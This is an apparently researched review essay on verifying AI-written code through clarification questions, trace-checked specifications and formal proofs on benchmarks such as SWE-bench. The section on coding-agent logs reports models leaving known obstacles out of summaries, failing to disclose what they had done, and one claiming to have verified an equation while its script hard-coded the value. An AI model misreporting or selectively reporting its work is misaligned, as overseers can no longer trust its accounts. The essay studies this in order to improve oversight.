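TiCoder looks for test inputs on which its candidate programs give different outputs. Lahiri notes that this requires sampling many plausible programs, which takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code. The method also fails when the samples are all wrong in the same way. Suppose the owner who asked to remove duplicates in the earlier example wants every repeated number dropped, but all 100 candidates keep one copy of each. They give the same output for [1,2,3,2,4], so a test with that input scores 0. The owner might still see that test by luck if no other test scores higher. An omission is just as hard to detect if no candidate handles the missing case.

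Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, measured how often disagreement between programs reveals an error. They had each of 16 models write ten programs per task and compared the outputs on 1,000 generated inputs. If a task has only one right output for each input, any disagreement means at least one program is wrong. But among the tasks with errors, the comparison found disagreement on only 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval, leaving no disagreement to ask the user about on the rest. Sampling 50 programs from GPT-4o instead of ten raised its detection rate from about 71% to 82%. These errors include ordinary bugs, so the figures don't show how often programs share a misreading of the request.

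Using several models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

Another approach is to make one model express the request in different ways. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, had models write each specification in two artificial formal languages, designed so that a specification can't keep the same structure in both. One HumanEval task asks whether a word or any of its rotations occurs inside another word, but doesn't say what should happen if the second word is empty. Of 22 valid specifications written in the ordinary way, 13 required the answer "true" for this case and two shared a reading that required "false". In one of the new languages, eight of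 ten specifications required "false". In the other, all ten required "true". The specifications in either language alone would have suggested near-consensus, but comparing the two sets showed that the user needed to decide what the answer should be.

Writing the specifications in different languages reduced shared errors but did not eliminate them. The rate at which two wrong specifications agreed with each other fell only from 25.2% to 21.9% on an extended version of HumanEval, and from 10.1% to 5.7% on a harder benchmark.

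### Asking before and after an agent writes the code

Newer systems for coding agents look for open questions in the request itself. In *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model lists possible questions and two plausible answers to each. It then writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. *CONTRA* keeps a question only if at least two programs in each group agree and the two groups give different outputs. The user can therefore still be asked about a reading of the request that would not appear in ordinary samples of programs, as long as the model lists the question.

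Fang and colleagues tested this on 419 incomplete requests for which the right questions were known, plus 80 complete ones. Each method could ask up to five questions per request. Averaged over four models, CONTRA found 38% of the needed questions, and 45% of the questions it asked were needed. ClarifyGPT, which starts from disagreement among programs as TiCoder does, found 28% of the needed questions, and 17% of those it asked were needed. But better questions had little effect on the final code. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% of programs for incomplete requests passed the benchmark's tests when CONTRA chose the questions, compared with 62.5% when the model chose its own.

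*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes Aporia, a programming assistant that asks yes-or-no questions about a feature's design and turns each answer into a set of tests. One question is whether a conference paper's authors should be able to see who reviewed it. Fourteen programmers added features to a conference management system, once with Aporia and once with the coding agent Claude Code, both running the same model. Afterwards, they described from memory what their code did. With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules they described conflicted with the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. For example, one participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, although the code let them open the paper's PDF.

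Participants using Aporia made about three times as many decisions as they did with Claude Code, and nine of the 14 said it raised points they hadn't considered. They had no settled intent on those points until they were asked. Reported cognitive load was about the same with both tools. Participants exercised more judgment and understood the result better, so the study is no evidence that people have less overseeing to do. With Aporia, their descriptions left out an average of 1.7 of the code's rules, compared with 2.6 with Claude Code, but the difference was not statistically significant.

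Questions can also come after the code is written. Fang and colleagues built a plugin for Claude Code that compares the request with the finished change and lists the decisions the agent made or put off. Across 40 changes to single functions, half of which had requests judged complete, the plugin listed 262 decisions, or about 6.6 per change. Of these, 116 were missing from the agent's own report. Fang and colleagues have not yet measured how much effort developers need to review such a list.

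## Specifications checked against traces of a running system

TiCoder has to ask the user because the program doesn't exist yet. Once software is running, a recording of a run shows what it does. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses such recordings to grade specifications that language models write for real systems. Its eleven systems all involve several threads or machines acting at once. The simplest is a spinlock from the Asterinas operating system. A thread waiting for a spinlock keeps trying until the lock is free. A much larger system is the Etcd data store's implementation of Raft, a protocol by which a group of machines elects a leader and agrees on a shared log.

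The specifications are in TLA+, a language that describes a system by its variables and the steps that may change them. *Specula* (2026), a paper on generating such specifications, distinguishes a model of how the system behaves from the invariants that define what counts as correct. A trace can test the model but not whether the invariants are the right ones, because it records what the system did, not what it should have done.

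### Checking a lock step by step

Dubray (2026), in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, extended the benchmark to specifications written in JavaScript and recorded new traces of the spinlock. The check works as follows:

1. Instrument the program. A patch makes the Asterinas kernel write a line to a log at each lock operation.
2. Record a run. A test has two threads compete for the lock.
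3. Map the log to the specification's variables. The spinlock has two: whether a thread holds the lock, and which thread that is. Each operation becomes a recorded step, with a state before, an action and a state after.
4. Test every step. A program puts the specification into the recorded state before, applies the action and compares the result with the recorded state after.

In Dubray's first recording, thread 0 takes the lock, thread 1 tries to take it without waiting and fails, and thread 0 releases it.

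| Recorded event | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|
| Thread 0 acquires | Free | Held by thread 0 |
| Thread 1 fails to acquire | Held by thread 0 | Held by thread 0 |
| Thread 0 releases | Held by thread 0 | Free |

Suppose the specification has two rules. Under the first, a thread that tries to acquire a free lock becomes its holder, and trying to acquire a held lock changes nothing. Under the second, a release frees the lock if the thread holds it and otherwise changes nothing. All three steps of the trace pass. If the release rule did nothing, the first two steps would still pass, but the third would fail because the specification would still have thread 0 holding the lock.

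A specification can allow every recorded step and still be weak, and a vacuous one would allow any trace. Dubray wrote a deliberately loose specification in which acquiring the lock could make any thread the holder, and it allowed all 28 steps in the full recording. Only 11 steps passed when the recorded result had to be the only one the specification allowed. This stricter test suits recordings in which each action has one possible result, but in many concurrent systems several results are legitimate and a good specification should allow them all.

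### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Cheng and colleagues tested four models from mid-2025, gave each five attempts and counted the best. They measured agreement with the traces as the share of the program's actions that a specification reproduced without error. On the spinlock, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100%, while GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 scored 80%. On Etcd Raft, only Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a specification without syntax errors, and it scored 7.7%. Translating the code statement by statement raised this to 15.4%.

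The translated specification also satisfied 92.3% of the benchmark's invariants for Etcd Raft. This is almost no evidence about Etcd, because the specification misdescribed most of what Etcd does. Models sometimes wrote out a classic TLA+ specification from their training data instead of describing the system they were given. According to Dubray, one model given Etcd's code produced, in effect, the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper.

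Dubray's study used four newer Claude models and two formats. The elaborate format required a particular programming pattern with extra internal variables. The simple one required only a function that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. In the table, a specification passes "every check" if it loads, software can explore its states without errors, it reproduces every recorded step, and it satisfies the invariants.

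| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinlock, elaborate format: steps reproduced, of 28 | 25 | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Spinlock, simple format: specifications passing every check, of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lock service, simple format: specifications passing every check, of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Etcd Raft, simple format: steps reproduced, of 97 | 83–93 | 95–97 | 83–95 | 49–93 |
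| Etcd Raft, simple format: specifications passing every check, of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same after one round of corrections | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Haiku's score of 6 out of 28 is no evidence that its specification models the lock. The specification never changes anything, and it scored 6 because six of the recorded steps leave the lock as it was. It still satisfied all three invariants because it never left its starting state.

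On Etcd Raft, most failures concerned the rule for voting in an election. In one recorded step, a machine that had voted for itself in the second election received a request from a candidate in the third. The machine moved on to the third election and voted for the candidate, but a typical failing specification had it move on and refuse the vote. To get corrections, Dubray showed each model the steps it had got wrong. Three of Sonnet's five rewrites fixed those steps but broke many others, and one reduced the number of correct steps from 95 to 59. Someone who rechecked only the reported failures would have seen that rewrite as an improvement.

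### What the recording leaves out

Unlike a proof, a trace check covers only the recorded steps. The spinlock has 18 combinations of state, action and thread that could appear in these recordings, and Dubray's 28 steps include eight of them. The steps don't show the spinning itself, because the kernel logs an acquisition only when the thread gets the lock. A thread that waited therefore looks the same as one that found the lock free.

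The mapping from log to variables can also be wrong. The lock service, which grants a lock to one client at a time, queues clients in the order their requests arrive. Dubray first assumed it used the order in which clients send them, which can differ because the network can reorder requests. The mistaken mapping turned ten real grants and releases into steps where nothing happened, until Dubray found the error and rebuilt the recordings.

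A failure can therefore come from the mapping as well as the specification. In the elaborate format, Fable's spinlock specification reproduced none of the 11 releases. Its release rule also required an internal variable to mark the thread as holding the lock. The recording has no such variable, so the check never set it and the release did nothing. When the specification runs forward from a free lock, it does release the lock. Dubray counts this as a defect in the specification, but the fault could equally be in how the check restores the state.

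The opposite can happen when an AI agent does the mapping. In SysMoBench's own procedure, a coding agent checked a TLA+ specification written by Haiku in which "acquire" means requesting the lock rather than getting it. The agent picked the log events that fit this reading and scored the specification 19 out of 19. The specification agrees with the trace under that reading, but someone still has to decide whether it is the reading they wanted.

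### Why the safety properties have to be stated separately

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as two threads holding a lock at once. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every thread releasing the lock it holds. Dubray took a correct spinlock specification and changed its release rule to do nothing. The changed specification still satisfied the same three safety properties. Two threads can never hold the lock at once if the first one keeps it forever. Checking the specification against the recorded releases exposes the fault immediately. Checking the liveness property would also expose it, but the JavaScript tools can't check liveness.

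Four of Fable's five specifications for Etcd Raft reproduced all 97 steps of the traces, but checking a safety property revealed a possible error that the traces could not. In these four specifications, a machine accepts the leader's figure for how many log entries are final without comparing it with the length of its own log. Software that tried arbitrary messages soon reached a state in which a machine counted as final entries that it did not have. Fable had correctly noted in a comment that a Raft leader never sends a figure exceeding the length of the recipient's log. Whether the specifications are wrong depends on whether they must cover messages that the protocol forbids, which Dubray's instructions to the models did not specify.

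Cheng and colleagues point out that if a specification matches the code completely, a violated invariant indicates a bug in the code. People supply their invariants and choose which actions a specification must model and which it should leave out. Adding Etcd Raft to the benchmark took one member of the team four days, and most of the work of adding a system is instrumenting it.

A specification that matches buggy code reproduces the bugs. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) gives an example from Dubray's own restaurant, where the payment software has to keep the register, the card terminal and the payment processor in agreement. Claude models wrote the software, and seven models from Anthropic and Mistral then wrote specifications of it. In the simple format, each model's specifications reproduced on average between 87.7% and 100% of 101 recorded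 steps. All 15 of Fable 5's specifications, across three formats, reproduced every step.

Some of those steps came from runs in which the software took $16.80 for a $21.80 order and marked the order paid. A specification had to reproduce this error to get full marks. When Dubray recorded the same scenarios on a corrected copy of the software, a handwritten specification that had matched all 101 old steps failed on six of the 99 new ones, the same six that the correction had changed.

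To find faults, Dubray needed statements of what must never happen. One, "no lost charge", forbids any state in which all of these hold:

- The processor has taken the money.
- The register shows the payment as declined or canceled.
- The register has no record of the payment.
- There is no note from which a recovery routine could find it.

Dubray then modeled the processor, the customer and the staff as well as the software, and a model checker searched every reachable state. The property held in ordinary operation, including the network failures the code was designed to handle, but not when other kinds of failure could occur. In the most serious case, an employee cancels while the request for a payment is still on its way. The cancellation finds nothing to cancel, the payment then appears on the terminal, and the customer can still pay for an order that the register shows as canceled. Dubray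 found seven such gaps, most with the model checker, and reproduced three by running the unmodified software.

The audit and the fix took roughly a day of machine work, but some decisions were left to the owner, Dubray. The properties came from the code's own comments and mechanisms, so they were only a guess at what Dubray wanted. A crash in the middle of a payment could also lose a charge, which Dubray accepted because staff are present, the bills are small and the logs are good enough to sort out a problem by hand. An early version of the fix refunded partial payments automatically. Dubray rejected this because the register has no refund permissions for individual employees, so the change would have let every employee issue refunds. The model checker could not have found this problem, because neither the code nor the stated properties specify who may issue a refund.

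The recordings had a gap that no property could fill, because they came from real runs of the payment software with an emulator in place of the payment processor. When the software sends the same request twice, the processor rejects the second and returns the identifier of the first payment. The code read the identifier from a particular field, and the emulator, which came from the same author and family of AI models as the code, put it there. The processor's own test server put it in a link instead. The code's recovery procedure would therefore never have run, although the code, the emulator and the recordings were all consistent. A single test against the processor's server revealed the mistake.

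### Logs and summaries from coding agents

The models that wrote spinlock specifications had no control over the kernel's log, but a coding agent that reports on its own work chooses which commands to run, which output to keep and what to mention. If the software that runs the agent captures a full log, the owner can conclude that the logged commands ran and produced the logged output. The owner can't rule out that other things happened if the agent selected what to report.

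OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models left out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls these "known obstacles", so the models knew about them. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The new models also took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated workplace tasks, so an agent can behave better while reporting less fully.

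Omissions are hard to catch because every sentence in the summary may be true. Checking each sentence against the log finds false statements, but finding an omission means going through the log and checking that the summary mentions each important event. An automatic rule that the summary must list every failed command would not help much. Agents run many commands that fail and then fix the problem, so a full list could make the missing file easy to overlook. Someone has to decide which obstacles the owner would want to know about.

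Models also sometimes misreport their own work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI canceled that model's October release after tests found several problems, including that it did not accurately disclose what it had and had not done. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. The script assigned the expected value directly instead of computing it from the integral. A genuine log of the script's output could have shown the right number, so the owner would have had to read the script to learn where the number came from.

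## Repository bugs fixed with tests and then with formal proofs

Tests and traces cover only what somebody ran. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate that a program that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests with randomly drawn inputs. They therefore want benchmarks to require a proof with each program. They also wrote formal specifications for six old SWE-bench bugs, and the specifications distinguished the buggy code from its fix where the projects' tests did not.

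Ma and colleagues extended the idea to all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Their benchmark, SWE-Proof, pairs each issue with a specification, an implementation and a proof, all written by AI agents. It keeps the original hidden tests, so researchers can compare what tests establish with what proofs add on the same issues. Each issue comes in three versions, one each for the verifiers Nagini, Velvet and Lean. Nagini checks Python code with added pre- and postconditions, and Velvet checks programs in a small language built on Lean. Both use an automatic solver to do the proving. In the Lean version, an agent writes the proof and Lean checks it.

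### From a bug report to a proof

In one issue, from the plotting library Matplotlib, a user reported that a histogram's density axis did not stretch to fit the whole histogram in the "step" style, although it did in other styles. Matplotlib was calculating the plot's bounds from a simplified outline, which can leave out points.

The specification is for a function that takes a list of points and returns the lowest and highest x and the lowest and highest y. Every point must lie within these bounds, and each bound must equal a coordinate of some point in the list. The first condition alone would be weak, because an enormous box would satisfy it. For an empty list, there is no result.

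Suppose the points are (0,0), (1,5) and (2,3). The specification allows only one box, with x from 0 to 2 and y from 0 to 5. If the simplified outline left out (1,5), the code would return 3 as the highest y. This would violate the specification because (1,5) would lie outside the resulting box.

The fix calls an existing Matplotlib function that can return either the simplified points or all of them. Verifying that function and everything it calls would be a much larger job. Ma and colleagues instead assume, as an axiom, that in its "keep all" mode the function returns exactly the points it was given, in the same order. The proof takes this axiom on trust, so it is part of the trusted base.

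The Lean implementation requests all the points, uses the first one as its initial bounds and widens them as it goes through the rest. The proof shows that this loop meets the specification for every list of points, provided the axiom is true. A separate Python patch makes the same change in Matplotlib itself, since that is the code the hidden tests run.

The specification doesn't mention histograms or axes. To write it, someone had to work out that the axis was wrong because one function returned bounds that were too small, and that the function should return tight bounds. The agent that wrote the specification could see the maintainers' fix.

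### The gates and the gaps they leave

Ma and colleagues admit an issue to the benchmark only after its specification and proof pass a series of checks called gates. Mechanical gates require the fixed implementation to verify and the original buggy one to fail against the same specification. Slightly altered versions of the fixed implementation should also fail, and 99.2% did across SWE-Proof and a second benchmark built the same way. Other gates check that the proof takes no shortcuts and that the maintainers' patch still passes the original tests.

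The remaining gates are adversarial audits. Language models look for wrong code that the specification accepts, correct code that it rejects, or an input on which an axiom is false. For each attack, they must produce a concrete program or input, which a machine then runs. If the attack succeeds, the specification goes back for revision.

One such revision concerned a Django fix, a single line that clears an object's identifier after a quick deletion. Auditors found two wrong programs that verified against an early Nagini specification. One read a count of deletions from the database, which in reality would require an extra query. The revised specification does not give the code access to that count.

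Auditors then wrote twenty programs to attack the revised specification, and one passed verification. That program cleared the identifier before the deletion and restored it if the deletion failed. To decide whether this exposed a flaw in the specification, Ma and colleagues turned the program into a real patch and ran Django's tests. The patch passed, so they counted the program as a correct alternative. This is a sensible approach, but it relies on the tests to assess the specification. OpenAI found that some of the benchmark's tests are faulty, and a specification adjusted to fit a faulty test can have the same fault.

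Ma and colleagues name three places where no proof can guarantee a match. They can only look for mismatches there.

| What has to match | How Ma and colleagues look for a mismatch |
|---|---|
| The specification and the intent | Auditors write correct and incorrect programs and check that the specification accepts and rejects the right ones |
| Each axiom and the unchanged function it describes | Software and auditors try many inputs on the real function |
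| The verified implementation and the Python patch | Software runs both on the same inputs, and an auditor compares them step by step |

The third gap exists because the verifier checks a model of the fix in another language, not the project's own code. For Velvet and Lean, an agent must translate that model back into Python before software can compare it with the patch. Ma and colleagues call this translation the weakest link in their guarantee. They found no disagreements in 129.8 million comparisons for SWE-bench Verified.

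The gates leave a lot of freedom in what a specification covers. For the one-line Django fix, the Velvet specification requires only that the code clear the identifier and report the right number of deletions. The Nagini specification also limits the code to one deletion request and requires it to keep the identifier if the database refuses the request. Both specifications passed every gate that applied to them, but a program can satisfy one without satisfying the other. A reviewer told only that the fix was "formally verified" would not know which of these requirements the proof covered.

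### How many test-passing patches were wrong

Ma and colleagues evaluated only one model, Claude Opus 4.8. They varied what they gave it along with the issue and how they judged its work. For the formal specifications, the table gives the range across the three verifiers.

| What the agent had | Passed the hidden tests | Passed a stricter check | The stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issue only | 85.0% | 58.2% | Search for counterexamples |
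| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% | Proof, and judges who compare it with the patch |
| A correct formal specification and a verifier | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% | Proof, and judges who compare it with the patch |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% | 80.0% | Search for counterexamples |

Given only the issue, Opus 4.8 wrote patches that passed the tests for 425 of the 500 issues. Language-model auditors then searched for inputs on which each patch went wrong, and 291 patches passed this audit. Ma and colleagues write that the audit overturned 26.8% of the patches that passed the tests, but the 134 overturned patches are 26.8% of all 500 issues and about 32% of the 425 passing patches.

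One appendix of the paper says that nobody had run this audit on the unaided patches, but two tables list it as complete. A similar audit of patches written with self-made English specifications overturned 29% or 32% of those that had passed (the paper gives both figures), so a rate of around 30% is plausible for the unaided patches too.

It is less clear how many of the 134 patches were wrong. The auditors' evidence was a test that the agent's patch failed and the reference patch passed, which proves that the two behave differently. If the issue didn't specify which behavior was correct, the agent's version may be just as acceptable. Ma and colleagues say they discarded claims about behavior the task doesn't require, but deciding what a task requires is a judgment about intent.

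*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports an independent manual check of 77 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests but behaved differently from the reference patch. The researchers judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. The most common reason for the difference in behavior, in 46.8% of cases, was that the two patches implemented similar logic in different ways.

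If only 28.6% of the 134 overturned patches were wrong, that would be about 38, or 9% of those that passed the tests. This estimate is probably too low, because it counts only certain errors and because Ma and colleagues had already discarded some irrelevant differences. The true share is likely between 9% and 32%, which includes the 19% that Shen and colleagues obtained with stronger tests.

Ma and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-Bench Pro, where the uncertainty is greater. On 242 of its Python tasks, Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 61.2% on the tests but only 17.4% after the audit, so auditors rejected about 72% of the passing patches. The reference patches change 146 lines on average, ten times as many as in SWE-bench Verified, although the issue descriptions are about the same length. A longer patch involves more choices that the description leaves open, and each is another place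 where an auditor can find a difference from the reference patch. OpenAI's audit also casts doubt on many of the benchmark's tasks.

### What a correct specification was worth

Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of issues unaided and on 95.1%, averaged over the three verifiers, when it received a correct formal specification. The improvement has more than one cause, because a specification reveals which functions need to change and the agent also had a verifier to check its work.

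To separate these effects, Ma and colleagues told the agent which functions and files to edit but gave it no specification. This raised its score to 88.2%, so the specification and verifier accounted for the remaining 6.9 points of the gain. In four repeated runs with Nagini, knowing where to edit accounted for more of the gain, and the specification and verifier together added only 4.1 of the 11.4 points. For fixes that involved several files, they added nothing on average once the agent knew where to edit.

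The agents that wrote the specifications also had the advantage of seeing the maintainers' fix and the hidden tests. One gate rejects a specification if it reveals more about the fix than the issue does, but Ma and colleagues had to relax this rule for 11 to 37 of the 500 issues, depending on the verifier.

In one scikit-learn issue, a user reported that the first in a list of probability thresholds could be greater than 1, which no probability can be, and suggested capping the thresholds at 1. The maintainers instead changed the first threshold to infinity, because it marks the point at which the classifier predicts no positives. The hidden tests require infinity, so the specification has to require it too. An agent that followed the user's suggestion would fail both the tests and the proof. The specification records the maintainers' decision, which an agent could not have known from the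 issue alone.

Ma and colleagues treat the scores with supplied specifications as an upper bound. The 95.1% measures how well the agent works from a specification written by someone who already knows the answer. An owner with a new issue has no such specification, and writing one means making the kind of decisions the maintainers made when they fixed the bug.

Even with these advantages, the formal specifications did not help on SWE-Bench Pro. Opus 4.8 passed the tests on 55.8% to 59.9% of tasks with a formal specification, compared with 61.2% when told only where to edit. Ma and colleagues suggest that a specification of the central behavior drew the agent's attention away from the rest of a large change.

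### Formal specifications compared with English ones

Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap between passing the tests and being correct. They base this on how much scores fell under the stricter check. The average score fell by 0.9 points with a correct formal specification and by 17.8 points with a correct specification in structured English, where each requirement follows a fixed sentence pattern such as "when this happens, the system shall do that."

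The English and formal conditions used different checks. For the English condition, auditors searched the Python patches for inputs on which they went wrong. For the formal conditions, a verifier checked the agent's model of the fix, and three language-model judges then decided whether the patch matched that model. The judges found a match in 99.3% of the cases they judged, but nobody searched those patches for counterexamples.

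The results with self-written specifications suggest that the formal check can be lenient. The average score fell by only 0.1 points when specifications were self-written, even though about half of those accompanying successful patches later failed an audit. A patch can evidently pass the formal check while its specification omits behavior an auditor would have tested. Verification against a correct specification is a much stricter test, but the verifier still checks the model rather than the patch.

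An appendix to the paper concedes most of this, and says the comparison does not show that structured English is a weaker way to state what code should do, because no work accepted by a verifier went through the counterexample search. On the hidden tests, the only measure both conditions shared, English did slightly better on SWE-bench Verified (97.8% against an average of 95.1%) and much better on SWE-Bench Pro (73.1%). The English documents often covered more, such as existing behavior that a fix must not disturb, because stating a requirement in prose takes no modeling.

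### What the agent's own specifications left out

Having the agent write its own specification is closer to ordinary use, where nobody has the answer yet. Opus 4.8 did no better on the hidden tests this way than without a specification. With Nagini, it also used more than twice as many input tokens, about 438,000 per issue instead of 200,000.

The order of work helps explain the lack of improvement. In about three-quarters of the Nagini runs that required both a patch and a proof, the agent edited the project before it had a specification that verified, so the proof certified a fix the agent had already chosen. In one run on the Django deletion issue, Opus 4.8 wrote the correct line almost immediately. The verifier then rejected two versions of its specification, both times for breaking Nagini's rules about access to data, so nothing in the feedback could have improved the patch.

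To examine specifications separately, Ma and colleagues gave the agent the issue and the code and asked it for a specification and an implementation that verified against it. Three language-model auditors then judged whether each specification was sound, complete, admissible and faithful, and whether its axioms were true. A majority had to accept all five properties.

| | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
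|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the audit | 46.0% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Failed on faithfulness | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |
| Failed on soundness | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |

In each of four repeated runs with Nagini, the agent's implementation verified against its own specification for at least 499 of the 500 issues. But about half the specifications failed the audit, and 95% of those failures involved faithfulness. These specifications usually described some functions correctly but left out part of what the fix had to do.

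A Django issue provides an example of such an omission. A user could crash the server by entering a huge number for the year in a date-selection form. Opus 4.8 extended the existing error handling so that the form returned "1234567821345678-1-1" instead of crashing. The maintainers' fix returns "0-0-0", which Django then rejects as an invalid date.

The agent's specification allowed only two outcomes, a valid date or some fallback. It did not define the fallback's text, so the agent's patch and the maintainers' patch both satisfied it. The specification verified on the first attempt, but the agent's patch failed the hidden tests. The agent had run the example from the issue and printed the wrong text, but it treated the absence of a crash as success. In a separate run, the agent wrote another specification with the same omission, and all three auditors rejected it as unfaithful.

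The auditors saw the maintainers' fix, the names of the hidden tests and the benchmark's own specification, none of which the agent had, and their explanations cite the required "0-0-0". The issue, as Ma and colleagues quote it, describes the crash and its cause but not what the form should return. A careful developer might well have realized that the form should report an invalid date, but could hardly have guessed the exact text. Some of the failures on faithfulness may therefore reflect details missing from the request, but the audit doesn't show how many.

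Opus 4.8 was also inconsistent. Over four attempts with Nagini, its specification passed every time for 24% of issues, sometimes for 48%, and never for 28%. At least one of the four passed for 72% of issues, so asking for several specifications could help an owner who can recognize the faithful one.

### What a reviewer learns from such a proof

Ma and colleagues also audited the specifications the agent wrote alongside its patches. Averaged over the three verifiers, 92.3% of the specifications failed when the patch had not resolved the issue, and 50.5% failed when it had.

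The second figure means that when a reviewer receives a patch with a proof, there is about an even chance that the specification is wrong or omits something the fix has to do, even if the patch passes every hidden test. Reading the specification can't replace reading the code, because an error may lie in the part the specification omits. But a poor specification is no reason to reject the patch, since with Nagini about 78% of the patches whose specifications failed the audit still resolved the issue.

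The verifier's approval gave the reviewer almost no new information. In one Nagini run, 86.1% of patches with a verified implementation passed the hidden tests, about the same as 85.0% for an agent that wrote no proof. Auditing the specification was much more informative. When the specification passed the audit, 2.1% of patches failed to resolve the issue, compared with 22.3% when it did not.

A reviewer can rely on such an audit only if the auditors judge accurately, and Ma and colleagues report no comparison with human judgments. They measured agreement among three separate votes by the same model. For the specifications written with Nagini patches, a stronger model reached a kappa of 0.861 on faithfulness and 0.871 on the overall verdict. The original auditors, who judged the specifications written without patches, reached 0.772 and 0.764. These values are high, but the three votes could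 agree because the model misread the specification the same way each time.

The auditors base much of their work on evidence that a machine can check. They run correct and incorrect programs through the verifier and test the axioms on the real functions. For the date form, these checks settled everything except faithfulness. The auditors had to judge whether the specification should have included the returned text.

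The stronger model's verdicts predicted test results it had not seen, which is better evidence of their accuracy. The odds that a patch would fail to resolve its issue were 13.5 times as high when its specification failed the audit, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 23. Difficulty could explain part of this association, since hard issues may lead to both bad specifications and bad patches. Ma and colleagues doubt that it explains everything, because the association came almost entirely from faithfulness and soundness, the properties that concern the required behavior.

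The paper is unclear about whether the stronger model saw the maintainers' fix. It lists the model's inputs as the specification, the issue and a verifier, but also describes the procedure as the same one in which auditors received the fix. If the model had the fix, its success at predicting the hidden tests is less impressive, because those tests were written to check that fix. A reviewer of new work would have no fix to consult and might do considerably worse.

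How much someone has to read also depends on who wrote the specification. Half the reference fixes in SWE-bench Verified change seven lines or fewer, while the median file containing the benchmark's specification, model and proof is 100 to 151 lines long, depending on the verifier. For a typical fix, checking the formal material would take longer than reading the patch. The agent's own specifications can be much shorter. Its specification for the Django deletion required little more than a cleared identifier, which was enough for that issue but left out most of what the benchmark's Nagini version covers.

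Larger changes might favor specifications. The reference patches in SWE-Bench Pro are ten times as long, but the Nagini specifications describe slightly fewer functions on average. Most of the additional lines repeat one change in many places or adjust supporting code. The hard part is then finding the few functions that matter. Opus 4.8 was worse at this, and only 31.0% to 49.2% of its specifications for those tasks passed the audit.

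## Programs that verify against weak or empty specifications

The specifications that Opus 4.8 wrote for SWE-Proof often covered only part of a fix, but a program can verify with much less than that. A verifier will even accept a program that has no postcondition, because there is then no requirement on the result to check. Vempaty and colleagues measured how often this happens with AI-written programs. They applied three checks in order, and only programs that passed one check went on to the next:

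1. The verifier accepts the program and its proof.
2. At least one postcondition refers to a condition or function defined in the specification file.
3. The specification captures what the user asked for.

Software can carry out the first two checks in full. Researchers can only approximate the third, by running the program on hidden tests or by checking which right and wrong answers the postcondition accepts.

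### A maximum function that returns 0

Vempaty and colleagues illustrate the checks with a function that should return the largest number in a list. Suppose the specification file correctly defines a condition, `MaxCorrect`, which requires that the result occur in the list and that no number in the list be larger. If the function has no postcondition, Dafny doesn't verify it against that definition. Dafny still verifies that the function finishes and never reads outside the list, but a function that always returns 0 would pass. The second check catches the problem because no postcondition mentions `MaxCorrect`.

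Suppose the function does have a postcondition requiring `MaxCorrect`, but `MaxCorrect` only requires the result to be at least 0. For the list [5,3,7], the function returns 0, and Dafny correctly proves that 0 is at least 0. The program passes the first two checks. It fails the third when someone tests the postcondition on the wrong answer 0, because the postcondition accepts it. If the list can contain negative numbers, the postcondition is also unsound, because it rejects -1, the right answer for [-3,-1].

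### What a 99.1% verification rate measured

*Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, 2025) describes a chatbot that writes a program in Dafny, verifies it and translates it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt this pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on every task in three collections of short Python exercises.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
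|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Verified | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Share of verified programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Share of verified programs with a postcondition that refers to the specification file | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the verified programs had no postcondition, so Dafny proved nothing about whether their functions returned the right result. Another 3.4% had postconditions that referred to nothing in the specification file. This is weaker evidence of an empty specification, because a postcondition written directly into the program, such as "the result is twice the input", can be complete.

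The prompt is a likely cause. Li and colleagues showed the model a sample task in which a function without a postcondition is followed by the user's examples, written as "expect" statements. Dafny assumes these statements are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Opus 4.7 followed the same pattern. Vempaty and colleagues did not test other prompts, but results for Java support this explanation. Of the 14,936 verified specifications in *Spec-Harness*, most of them written by six language models, 22.7% had no postcondition. With the same models, the share was about a third for two of the three families of prompts and only 2.6% for the other. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications accepted most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs, so many that had a postcondition still fell short.

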